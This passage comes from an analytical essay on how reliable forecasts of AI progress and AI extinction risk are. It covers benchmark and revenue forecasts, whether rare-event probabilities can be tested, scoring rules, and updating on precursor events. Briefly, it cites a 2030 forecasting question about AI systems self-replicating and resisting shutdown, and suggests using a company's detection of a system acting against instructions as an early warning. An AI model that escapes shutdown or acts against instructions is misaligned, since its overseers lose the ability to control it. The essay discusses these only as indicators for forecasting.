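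The test could easily have missed a real link between skill and worry, so it doesn't show that all the estimates are equally good or that forecasting skill is useless for judging extinction risk. With around a hundred participants, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.2 in either direction. Luck also affects a score based on 38 questions, which weakens any correlation between scores and worry. Suppose the true correlation between skill and worry is 0.3, and only a quarter of the variation in people's scores reflects skill. The expected correlation between scores and worry is then 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15, which would probably be indistinguishable from zero in a study of this size.

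Most of the questions were also not about AI. Someone who can predict the price of hydrogen may know nothing about whether people can control a superintelligence. The next batch of XPT questions, which resolves in 2030, includes a more relevant one, on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

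### Benchmarks and revenue

Evidence that forecasters were too cautious about AI predates the XPT. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of benchmark scores. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark, and the actual score fell in the far upper tail of the range they thought possible.

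People who expect rapid progress have since done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 people's predictions for 2025. AI Digest ran the survey, and most respondents heard of it through AI Digest's newsletter or social media posts. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as extinction.

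| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
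| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, although the starting values make some look more impressive than they were. OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-Bench score to nearly 72%, and some respondents knew this. The least accurate benchmark forecasts were for Cybench. Some respondents hadn't extended its past trend, and others thought companies would avoid publishing a score that made their models look dangerous.

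Forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory were worse. Many people assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. They also expected public concern about technology to rise much more than it did.

The survey provides another test of whether people's beliefs about the distant future are related to the accuracy of their short-range forecasts. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later. Those who expected them later were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not significant.

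In 2026, AI again progressed faster than most panels had forecast. In April and May, LEAP asked its members to forecast the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person would need. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a median forecast of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

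Benjamin Todd (2026) gives more examples in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd, who joined the LEAP panel in 2025, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. The median LEAP expert forecast only 75% for 2030, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

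Todd chose these examples for an essay arguing that people underestimated AI, so they may not be typical. He also notes that he was right, like most forecasters, to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now. He explains his errors by saying that progress had sped up in 2024 and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. The XPT results suggest following the trend, but when a trend has just changed, a forecaster still has to decide whether to follow the old trend or the new one.

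### Dates for human-level AI

In its survey, AI Impacts asks researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) lists the years by which the researchers gave this a 50% chance of happening.

| Survey | Median date | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
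| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The median date moved 19 years earlier, and most of that change came in the year after ChatGPT's release. If all researchers had learned about AI between surveys was that human-level machines had not yet arrived, the date should have moved later. For example, someone who thinks these machines have the same small chance of arriving every year will always put the median the same number of years ahead. A forecaster whose median was 45 years ahead in 2016 would then have said 2069 in 2024.

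The shift shows that opinions changed, but we can't yet tell whether the new forecasts are right because their dates haven't arrived. Different people also answered each time. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. As Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, analysts must then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. Both steps require judgement, so the exact years depend on the analysts' choices. In 2024, respondents also forecast when AI would be able to automate every occupation, and their median answer was 2098.

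Another date from the same survey has already proved far too late. According to Todd, the median respondent in December 2024 expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. That is 12 years after respondents expected machines to outperform people at everything. Few people would give both answers after thinking about them together, although the two don't quite contradict each other, because machines better than any mathematician might still need years to solve such a problem.

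### The Millennium Prize question

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked its panel for the probability that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of them. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert forecasts of 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar forecasts. The experts disagreed widely. For 2030, a quarter of them gave 10% or less and another quarter gave at least 50%.

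AI solved two of the problems in 2026. In September, OpenAI announced that it had settled the Navier–Stokes problem by having some groups of AI agents try to prove the claim and others try to disprove it. The prize version of the problem, as Quanta Magazine explains, is whether the equations for flowing fluids can break down for a fluid in three-dimensional space with no boundaries. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which computers can check mathematics. Two groups of Lean specialists confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026).

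One outcome can't refute a forecast of 20%, but the panel put most of the probability after 2030, and the proofs came about a year after the survey. Other forecasters made similar mistakes. Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027, because he expected original ideas to be much harder for AI than difficult exercises with known answers. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast from 17 people was December 2035, though the question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), requires that AI work independently and that a journal publish the result.

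The LEAP question is not yet settled under its rules. Murphy and colleagues require a credible report from the Clay Institute that a solution was found by AI, or by people who say AI substantially helped them. If people found it with AI's help, most of a panel of five specialists must also agree that AI's contribution was original, important and probably essential. Without a credible report from the institute, the answer is no. The Forecasting Research Institute had apparently announced no answer by early December 2026. The Clay Institute was still considering how its prize rules, written before modern AI, apply to the Riemann proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

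The delay could reverse some of the scores. The Clay Institute accepts a solution only after at least two years have passed since publication and mathematicians generally agree that it is right. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, therefore gave just 2% for 2027, then 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, as he explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. On his reading, a proof published in November 2026 can't count before late 2028. The answer for 2027 would then be no, and the experts' 10% would get an excellent Brier score of 0.02, even though AI had solved two problems by the end of 2026. If a prompt statement from the Clay Institute is enough, the answer could be yes, and the same forecast would score 1.62.

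The experts' comments suggest that a low forecast could reflect quite different beliefs. Some experts had noticed the two-year rule. Others argued that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, or that current AI couldn't produce the deep new concepts needed. Those who relied on the rule may have been right about both AI and the timing, but those who thought AI incapable of such work were wrong, regardless of how their forecasts scored.

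### Predictions that came too soon

Some well-known people have made the opposite error. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent public predictions and had graded five by September. It marked four as missed:

- Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make training new radiologists pointless by 2021;
- Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025;
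- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025;
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The one success was a prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad by 2025. The site looks for the loudest predictions, which are probably bolder than most, so one success in five is not a fair estimate of how often AI forecasts come true. But the list does include two of the people newspapers quote most often on the probability of catastrophe. Todd judges that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. He estimates that things they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

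The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI automating its own research and rapidly becoming superhuman. Todd cites its authors' later assessment that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, something the scenario placed 30 months after publication would happen three to 13 months late. In some respects, the scenario was too slow. For example, it had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

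The authors meant the scenario as the single most likely course of events, not as a median forecast. Technology forecasts usually have a long tail of possible delays, so the most likely date comes before the median, and the authors should have expected events to run somewhat late. In late 2025 they moved their dates later, and in November 2026 they moved them sharply earlier. They now all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow its development.

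Two large revisions within about a year suggest that nobody should rely heavily on the exact date. They also show forecasters responding to evidence, as they should. The LEAP panel also responded to evidence, though more slowly. When 264 experts and superforecasters answered the same question twice, nine months apart, they raised their forecasts of AI's impact by 2040. On a ten-point scale of technological importance, the experts' mean rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39.

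### Forecasts over decades

All the tests so far cover at most a few years, while many estimates of extinction risk run to 2100. We have very little evidence about accuracy over such long periods. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) checked forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on topics where expertise gave no advantage at short range.

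That is mildly encouraging for experts, but the researchers deliberately chose subjects that change slowly. Most countries without nuclear weapons in 1988 still have none, so a forecaster could do well just by knowing how rarely countries acquire them. Extinction from superintelligent AI would be sudden and unprecedented, so that kind of knowledge would mostly reinforce what the forecaster already assumed about how fast the world changes.

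In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser, then at Open Philanthropy, reviewed past attempts to forecast at least ten years ahead and concluded that they reveal surprisingly little about how accurate such forecasts are. Many predictions were too vague to check, and few came with probabilities. Researchers seldom had a simple rule to compare them with, so a high success rate might only mean that the questions were easy. The XPT avoids most of these problems, but its long-range forecasts cannot be checked for decades.

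*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, notes that superforecasters in one field are not necessarily superforecasters in others, and that experts are often poor forecasters even in their own field.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI can now compete with the best human forecasters on short-range questions. In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, in a field of hundreds of entrants. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that AI also took second and fifth place. In July of that year, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI was about as accurate as superforecasters on ForecastBench, its continually updated set of questions.

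A direct contest on Metaculus gives a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team scored 20 points per question worse than the professionals. By the summer of 2026 the gap was 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system. Combining all 274 systems gave much worse results than combining the best ten.

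Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes ForecastBench as a measure in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). It objects that AI systems are compared with scores that superforecasters earned in 2024 on different questions. It adds that many questions concern weather, sport or share prices, where access to data helps more than judgement, and that one system may eventually win by luck because new ones are tested every two weeks. These objections are reasonable but apply less to the Metaculus contest, where people and AI are scored against each other. Good Judgment made them before the July result.

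Accuracy on such questions is little evidence of whether a model's 10% estimate for extinction is sound. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Governments need answers to conditional questions before choosing a policy. Researchers expect AI to improve gradually and are preparing a better test.

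AI offers one new way to study forecasting. Developers can give a system only the information available on some past date, ask it to predict what happened next, and then repeat the test with different instructions. They can't do this with a person, because they can't erase the person's memory. The same method could in principle test forecasts over decades, but only if the model had learned nothing about the later years in training.

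### Errors about speed and errors about harm

Most of this record concerns how quickly AI improves. An estimate of extinction risk also depends on what happens once AI is powerful:

P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI arrives in time) × P(catastrophe if it does)

The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument gave powerful AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070 and a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe if it did, which multiply to 2.4%. If its arrival were certain, their estimate would rise to 6%, or 2.5 times as high. In the adversarial collaboration, the two camps' estimates differed by a factor of about 170, even though both already expected AI to do nearly all mental work by 2100. Faster progress than the skeptics expected therefore can't close most of that gap unless their view of the danger also changes.

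But it could change their view of the danger. LEAP's experts thought a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. For anyone who agrees, the surprises of 2025 and 2026 affect both terms of the equation. Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further in a comment that thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI good at anything people can reliably test, including improving AI. If he is right, superintelligence may come sooner, but he needs a separate argument to show that people would fail to control it.

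The few resolved forecasts that bear more closely on harm are mostly about dangerous abilities. Respondents to the 2025 survey forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, and it did. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.2 seems to have given meaningful help to people with only basic training, which many had doubted a model could do. The median respondent gave better than even odds that the ratings for cybersecurity and for models acting on their own would rise, and both did.

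These results suggest that forecasters can underestimate dangerous abilities as well as mathematical ones. But a higher rating means only that a company thinks its model could help someone build a weapon. Actual harm also depends on who wants to cause it, what else they need and how well others defend against them. Even forecasters who correctly predicted the rise in AI's abilities in 2025 misjudged how people would respond, expecting a public reaction several times larger than the one that came.

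## What a track record can show about a rare event

Most scored forecasts have been about events with a fair chance of happening. A forecaster who does well on those could still give probabilities that are far too high or too low for events that almost never happen, and human extinction may be one of them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if a forecaster systematically overstates rare risks, no realistic number of scored forecasts would reveal it. They support this with a calculation whose result depends heavily on how the forecasters are compared.

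### Two forecasters and a 1% floor

Suppose two forecasters, F and G, answer a long series of yes-or-no questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every true probability, and F always reports it. G does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. F is therefore the better forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of a better average score than G with the log score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

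Call the floor ε, here 0.01. G's answers are wrong on only one question in 100, and by less than a percentage point. Averaged over all questions, F's advantage on the log score is about ε²/4, or 0.000025 per question. Luck matters far more, since the variance of a single log score is 0.25. Narayanan and Kapoor have F and G answer different questions, so the luck of both adds up. The number of questions each must answer is then

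N = 1.645² × 2 × 0.25 / 0.000025² ≈ 2 billion

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to a 95% chance. Narayanan and Kapoor's figure is lower because they worked out only how the answer grows as ε shrinks (as 1/ε⁴) and left out the constants. The same method gives 1.9 trillion for the Brier score, close to their figure. On their assumptions, the task is even more hopeless than they thought.

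But much of the difficulty comes from giving F and G different questions, because F may simply get harder ones. In a tournament, everyone can answer the same questions. F and G would then give identical answers to 99% of them and receive identical scores, so most of the luck would cancel out. The variance that remains is that of the gap between their scores, which is also about 0.000025:

N = 1.645² × 0.000025 / 0.000025² ≈ 110,000

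Only one in 100 of those questions helps distinguish F from G. An organiser who asked only about events with a probability below 1% would need about 1,100 questions.

| Questions | Needed with the log score | Needed with the Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different for F and G, all probabilities | 2 billion | 1.9 trillion |
| Same for both, all probabilities | 110,000 | 81,000 |
| Same for both, all below 1% | 1,100 | 810 |

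These figures assume total scores follow a bell curve. That is slightly optimistic for the last row, because only about five of the 1,100 events would happen. An exact calculation for the log score gives about 1,400 events. The Brier score does at least as well as the log score when F and G answer the same questions, so the scoring rule was not the main problem.

G's mistake is also a mild one. The events below 1% have an average probability of 0.5%, so G typically overstates them by a factor of two. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about much larger errors, such as giving 1% to events that have a one-in-a-million chance, and these are easier to catch. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events of that kind and none of them happens. That record is about 20 times as likely if the true probability was one in a million:

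0.999999³⁰⁰ / 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 20

So the results of 300 suitable questions would be strong evidence against this forecaster. But probabilities eventually become too small to tell apart in practice, because it would take about 330,000 non-events to favour one in a million over one in 100,000 by the same margin.

The harder problem is finding 300 suitable questions. They have to be independent, and similar enough to extinction from AI that skill on them carries over. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger here. They say that an excellent record on elections is no reason to trust a forecaster about something quite unlike an election. A forecaster might judge 300 unlikely earthquakes and coups well and still overstate or understate the danger from AI. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) gives a mathematical version of this problem for forecasts of quantities, with weather data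 among its examples. Such forecasts can be well calibrated by the usual tests and still be unreliable for extreme values.

### Separating 0.38% from 3%

The XPT's superforecasters and AI experts gave median probabilities of 0.38% and 3% for extinction from AI by 2100. To find out which is closer to the truth by counting, we would need many separate worlds, each developing advanced AI under similar conditions. The number needed depends on how much evidence one world provides on average. If 3% is right, that is

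0.03 × ln(0.03/0.0038) + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.9962) ≈ 0.036

Odds of 20 to 1 are log odds of ln(20), or about 3.0, so reaching them would take about 83 worlds if 3% is right. If 0.38% is right, each world adds about 0.019 to the log odds on average, and it would take 160. Evidence builds up more slowly in that case because almost every world survives, and most would survive even if the risk were 3%.

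We have only one world, so we can observe only one outcome. If humanity reaches 2100, the odds in favour of the superforecasters' figure over the experts' will rise by a factor of 0.9962/0.97, or 1.027. Someone who had thought the two figures equally likely to be right would then give the superforecasters' figure a 50.7% chance. Extinction would be stronger evidence, favouring the experts' figure by about eight to one, but no one would be alive to use it.

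Even on ordinary questions, forecasters need long records to show skill, because a perfectly calibrated group can easily look mediocre on a short one. *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record* describes a simulation that drew random outcomes for 64 yes-or-no questions about AI on Metaculus, assuming that the community's forecasts were perfectly calibrated. In nearly a quarter of the runs, the forecasts got a Brier score worse than 0.207 (on the scale from 0 to 1), which is not far from the 0.25 that someone would get by always answering 50%.

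Testing many forecasters at once creates the opposite problem, because some will look skilled by luck. *The copier line* examines 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, where most recent entrants are AI systems, and finds that none beat the market price once the results are corrected for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 26 of 527 forecasters with no real advantage would pass a 5% significance test.

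Records of long-range forecasts are even scarcer. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found only eight questions on the site with a scorable forecast made five years before the question resolved. That is too few to judge long-range forecasting in general, let alone forecasts of events with a probability below 1%.

### Forecasts below 5%

The tournament that made superforecasters famous avoided rare events. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) explains that the organisers chose questions that experts thought had a 10% to 90% chance of a yes. A question such as whether nuclear war would kill more than 100 million people the next day would have been useless, because almost everyone would have got it right. The paper was a reply to the risk analyst Nassim Taleb and his co-authors, who had called superforecasting a masquerade. In it, Tetlock and his colleagues defend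 the results on the questions they did ask, but expect the benefit of their training and selection methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer. Nobody had tested how rare events could be before the benefit disappeared.

Tetlock and colleagues also give rough figures for how well forecasters tell real threats from false ones in the range they tested. To catch half of the real threats, a superforecaster would have to raise a false alarm in 16% of the harmless cases, and a regular forecaster in 31%. Suppose these rates carried over to threats that are real only once in 100 cases. Among 10,000 cases, the superforecaster would catch 50 of the 100 real threats and raise almost 1,600 false alarms, so only about 3% of their alarms would be justified, compared with 1.6% of the regular forecaster's. The superforecaster does better, but a government acting on either one's warnings would mostly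 be responding to false alarms.

Some evidence suggests that people can make useful distinctions between small probabilities. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist who studied how much accuracy forecasters gain by giving precise probabilities, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains were highest for very small probabilities. He gave 5% and 2% as an example of a difference that matters for policy. But even 2% is more than five times the superforecasters' estimate for extinction from AI.

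Studies of calibration don't agree on whether people's low forecasts are too high or too low, but two suggest they are too low. Moore, Swift and colleagues found in *Confidence Calibration in a Multi-Year Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* that forecasters were overconfident by about three percentage points, especially in their most confident forecasts. One older analysis of Metaculus found that events that individual users gave less than about a 20% chance happened more often than forecast, and that forecasts of 1% were clearly too low. Anyone applying either finding to extinction would raise the low estimates.

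*Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* found, by contrast, that prices on the betting site Manifold overstated the chance of a yes by about eight percentage points on average three days after a market opened, and by one point near the end. This is weak evidence. The analysis excluded some markets on the basis of facts nobody knew when the bets were made. After a reader pointed this out, the author announced that the post would be withdrawn. More than 6,000 of the markets were about people's New Year's resolutions, so the error may reflect optimism more than how people judge rare events. An average error of eight points also can't apply to a forecast of 1%, which can be at most one point too high.

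People may make different mistakes about likely events than about unlikely ones. Metaculus' *Analysis of 20,000 predictions* (2016) suggests that forecasters tend to overlook the many ways a likely event can fail to happen, while an unlikely event usually has only a few ways of happening. This doesn't tell us which way to correct an estimate of extinction, because a 1% chance of extinction is also a 99% chance of survival. Someone who starts from survival may overlook ways it could fail, while someone who starts from a particular story about AI may overlook how many things that story requires.

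Ignorance can also push estimates up. titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a huge eruption in the next 50 years. Ed knows little about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't, so he says 5%. That is roughly 700 times the scientific estimate of about 0.007%. If Ed answered 60 such questions this way and none of the events happened, that result would be more than 20 times as likely if the true chances were near zero as if they were 5%. Ed could learn from that record, but there aren't 60 similar questions about superintelligence to test him on.

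Estimates of extinction risk can differ enormously, and there is no track record to check them against. In one survey that titotal describes, AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. The public's estimates were far lower when the Forecasting Research Institute asked for odds instead of percentages. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity on the institute's announcement of the XPT results, expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters but called low-probability forecasting "very little studied".

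*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023) describes two tests the institute has proposed for top forecasters. One checks whether their judgments of tiny probabilities contradict one another. The other puts them in simulated worlds where the organisers know the true probabilities, so the test doesn't depend on scarce real events. The institute was also trying out questions about whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning.

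One reader of the proposal suggested that forecasters first choose a range, such as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and then narrow it down. Another pointed out that falling below the XPT's threshold of 5,000 survivors means losing 99.99994% of the population, and suspected that many forecasters were picturing a loss of 99% to 99.99%. Asking about several levels of loss would show whether they were. After scoring the XPT's first 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute still listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts as future work, so nobody can yet say how much these changes would help.

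### Does log scoring push estimates up?

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the log score encourages people to overstate rare risks. It penalizes underestimates so heavily that, they conclude, a forecaster unsure of the probability should report the higher end of the plausible range.

An example shows that this is wrong. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of some event is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%. The mean is 0.37%.

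| Forecast | Expected log score (closer to 0 is better) |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (the median) | −0.0266 |
| 0.37% (the mean) | −0.0244 |
| 1% (the highest) | −0.0271 |

The mean gives the best expected score, and the highest value does worse than the median. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that reporting the mean gives the best expected log score, but suggest that the median may be closer to what we intuitively regard as a person's true belief. The choice matters because the mean here is almost four times the median. But if the three possibilities are equally likely, events of this kind will happen 0.37% of the time, so the mean is the right probability for a bet or a decision. It also gives the best expected Brier score.

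The log score doesn't favor high estimates either. If the true probability is 1%, saying 10% worsens the expected score by 0.071, while saying 0.1% worsens it by only 0.014. Someone who says 10% does slightly worse than an accurate forecaster every time the event fails to happen, whereas someone who says 0.1% usually does slightly better and very occasionally does much worse.

Forecasters can be tempted to misreport small probabilities in either direction. Someone who fears a very bad score may overstate them, while someone who wants to win a short tournament may understate them, because the rare events probably won't happen before the prizes are awarded. The proof that honest forecasts earn the best expected score assumes that forecasters care only about that score, but real forecasters may care about their rank or reputation.

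Scoring forecasts of extinction would push estimates down. Nobody will collect a score if humanity dies out, so a forecaster who wants a good score needs to consider only the worlds in which it survives, and in those worlds the best forecast is 0% under either rule. Karger and colleagues' case for log scoring therefore applies mainly to unlikely events that leave people alive to score the forecasts. The incentive to forecast low can't explain the XPT's figures, because no prize depended directly on the accuracy of its forecasts for 2100.

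### Learning from precursor events

We could learn more, and sooner, from some of the events that would come before a catastrophe than from survival to 2100. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a US president would have done differently in late 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. That is an elevenfold rise in the odds, which would be justified if the warning signs in those briefings were 11 times as likely to appear before a pandemic as when none was coming.

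The same rule applies to any precursor:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the event on one view / chance of the event on the other)

An event that both sides expect equally can't show which side is right, even if it is alarming. In the XPT, people who were very worried about AI and people who weren't gave similar forecasts on 45 shorter-range indicators, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. Morris concludes that at least some of these questions failed as early warnings. Superforecasters on the LEAP panel gave a 70% chance that by the end of 2050 there will be an AI disaster far smaller than extinction, and the panel's experts gave 62%. Such a disaster would favour the superforecasters' view by 1.13 to 1, although superforecasters have usually been less worried than experts about extinction.

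Participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration disagreed much more sharply on the 2030 question about replication and shutdown. The median concerned participant put the chance of a yes at 25%, and the median skeptic put it at 1%. A reader might start out thinking each camp equally likely to be right.

If the answer is yes, the odds become 25 to 1 in favour of the concerned camp, a probability of 96%. If it is no, they become 0.75 to 0.99, a probability of 43%. The reader can then use these probabilities to weight the camps' own estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned camp's estimate was 25% after a yes and 22.8% after a no, while the skeptics' was 1% after a yes and 0.1% after a no. The reader's estimate after a yes would be 0.96 × 25% + 0.04 × 1%, or about 24%.

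| | Chance that the concerned camp is right | Risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 50% | 12% |
| After a yes | 96% | 24% |
| After a no | 43% | 10% |

An undecided reader would thus learn much more from a yes than the participants expected to, because the reader would also learn which camp's forecast was better. Neither camp thought a yes would change its own estimate by more than a few percentage points. A no would also be useful. It would favour the skeptics by 1.32 to 1, about as strongly as humanity's avoiding a catastrophe until 2100 would, and it would be available 70 years earlier.

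This update is probably too large, because it assumes that each camp is either right about everything or wrong about everything. The skeptics could be wrong about what AI will be able to do by 2030 and still be right that people would contain it. Suppose the reader moves half of the skeptics' 50% to a third view, under which a yes also has a 25% probability but the risk of catastrophe is 1% either way. A yes would then raise the chance that the concerned camp is right to 66%, and the reader's overall estimate from 12% to 17%. The result therefore depends on which explanations the reader considered beforehand, as well as on the numbers assigned to them.

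Several precursor events together would give stronger evidence than one. If three independent events all happened, and each was three times as likely on one view as on the other, the odds would shift by a factor of 27. Karger and colleagues recommend choosing early warnings that are closely related to the long-range outcome but only weakly related to one another, because related events partly repeat the same evidence, as the four AI results in the XPT did. Events that test people's ability to contain AI, such as whether a company notices and stops a system that is acting against instructions, would add more than another record benchmark score. Forecasters need to state how likely each event is on each view before it happens, because afterwards both sides can easily say they expected it.

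## Stating the uncertainty and using the estimate

Someone who updates on precursor events can choose only among explanations they have already thought of. A calculated probability has a similar weakness, because it is reliable only if the argument behind it is sound. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how to allow for the chance that the argument is flawed.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

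Suppose a scientific report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the report's argument is sound, the report gives only P(X | A), the probability of X if A is true. The probability we want is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure. Almost all of the risk comes from this possibility, so a more precise calculation within the same argument would barely change the total.

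A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and papers can have serious flaws without being bad enough to retract. The flaw can lie in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin put Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

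Safety arguments for physics experiments have had flaws too. Before a particle accelerator opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, physicists calculated that it had less than a 2 in a billion chance per year of producing a dangerous clump of "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert the whole planet into strange matter. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument had a 0.3% chance of being flawed.

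The safety argument did turn out to have a flaw. The physicists had treated Earth's survival as evidence of safety, without the correction for survival that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues made to humanity's record. Two researchers noticed and corrected this only after the accelerator had been running for five years. Their estimate of the risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't necessarily mean that the danger is real.

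Allowing for the chance that the reasoning is wrong changes the lowest estimates of AI risk the most. David Thorstad's answers to Carlsmith's six steps gave a 0.00002% chance of catastrophe. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that Thorstad's reasoning contains a serious mistake, and would put the risk at 1% if it does. The reader's estimate is then about 0.05%, or 2,500 times Thorstad's.

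Thorstad might reject both of the reader's figures, and the formula can't settle that disagreement because the figures are its inputs. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no model can estimate the probability that it is itself wrong, so a forecaster who allows for this always has to guess. But leaving out the second term is also a guess, because it treats the term as zero.

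The formula is meant for the result of an explicit argument, such as a chain of steps. A superforecaster who answers 0.38% after weighing everything may already have allowed for mistakes, so applying the formula to that answer could count the same doubt twice.

### Correcting a very high estimate

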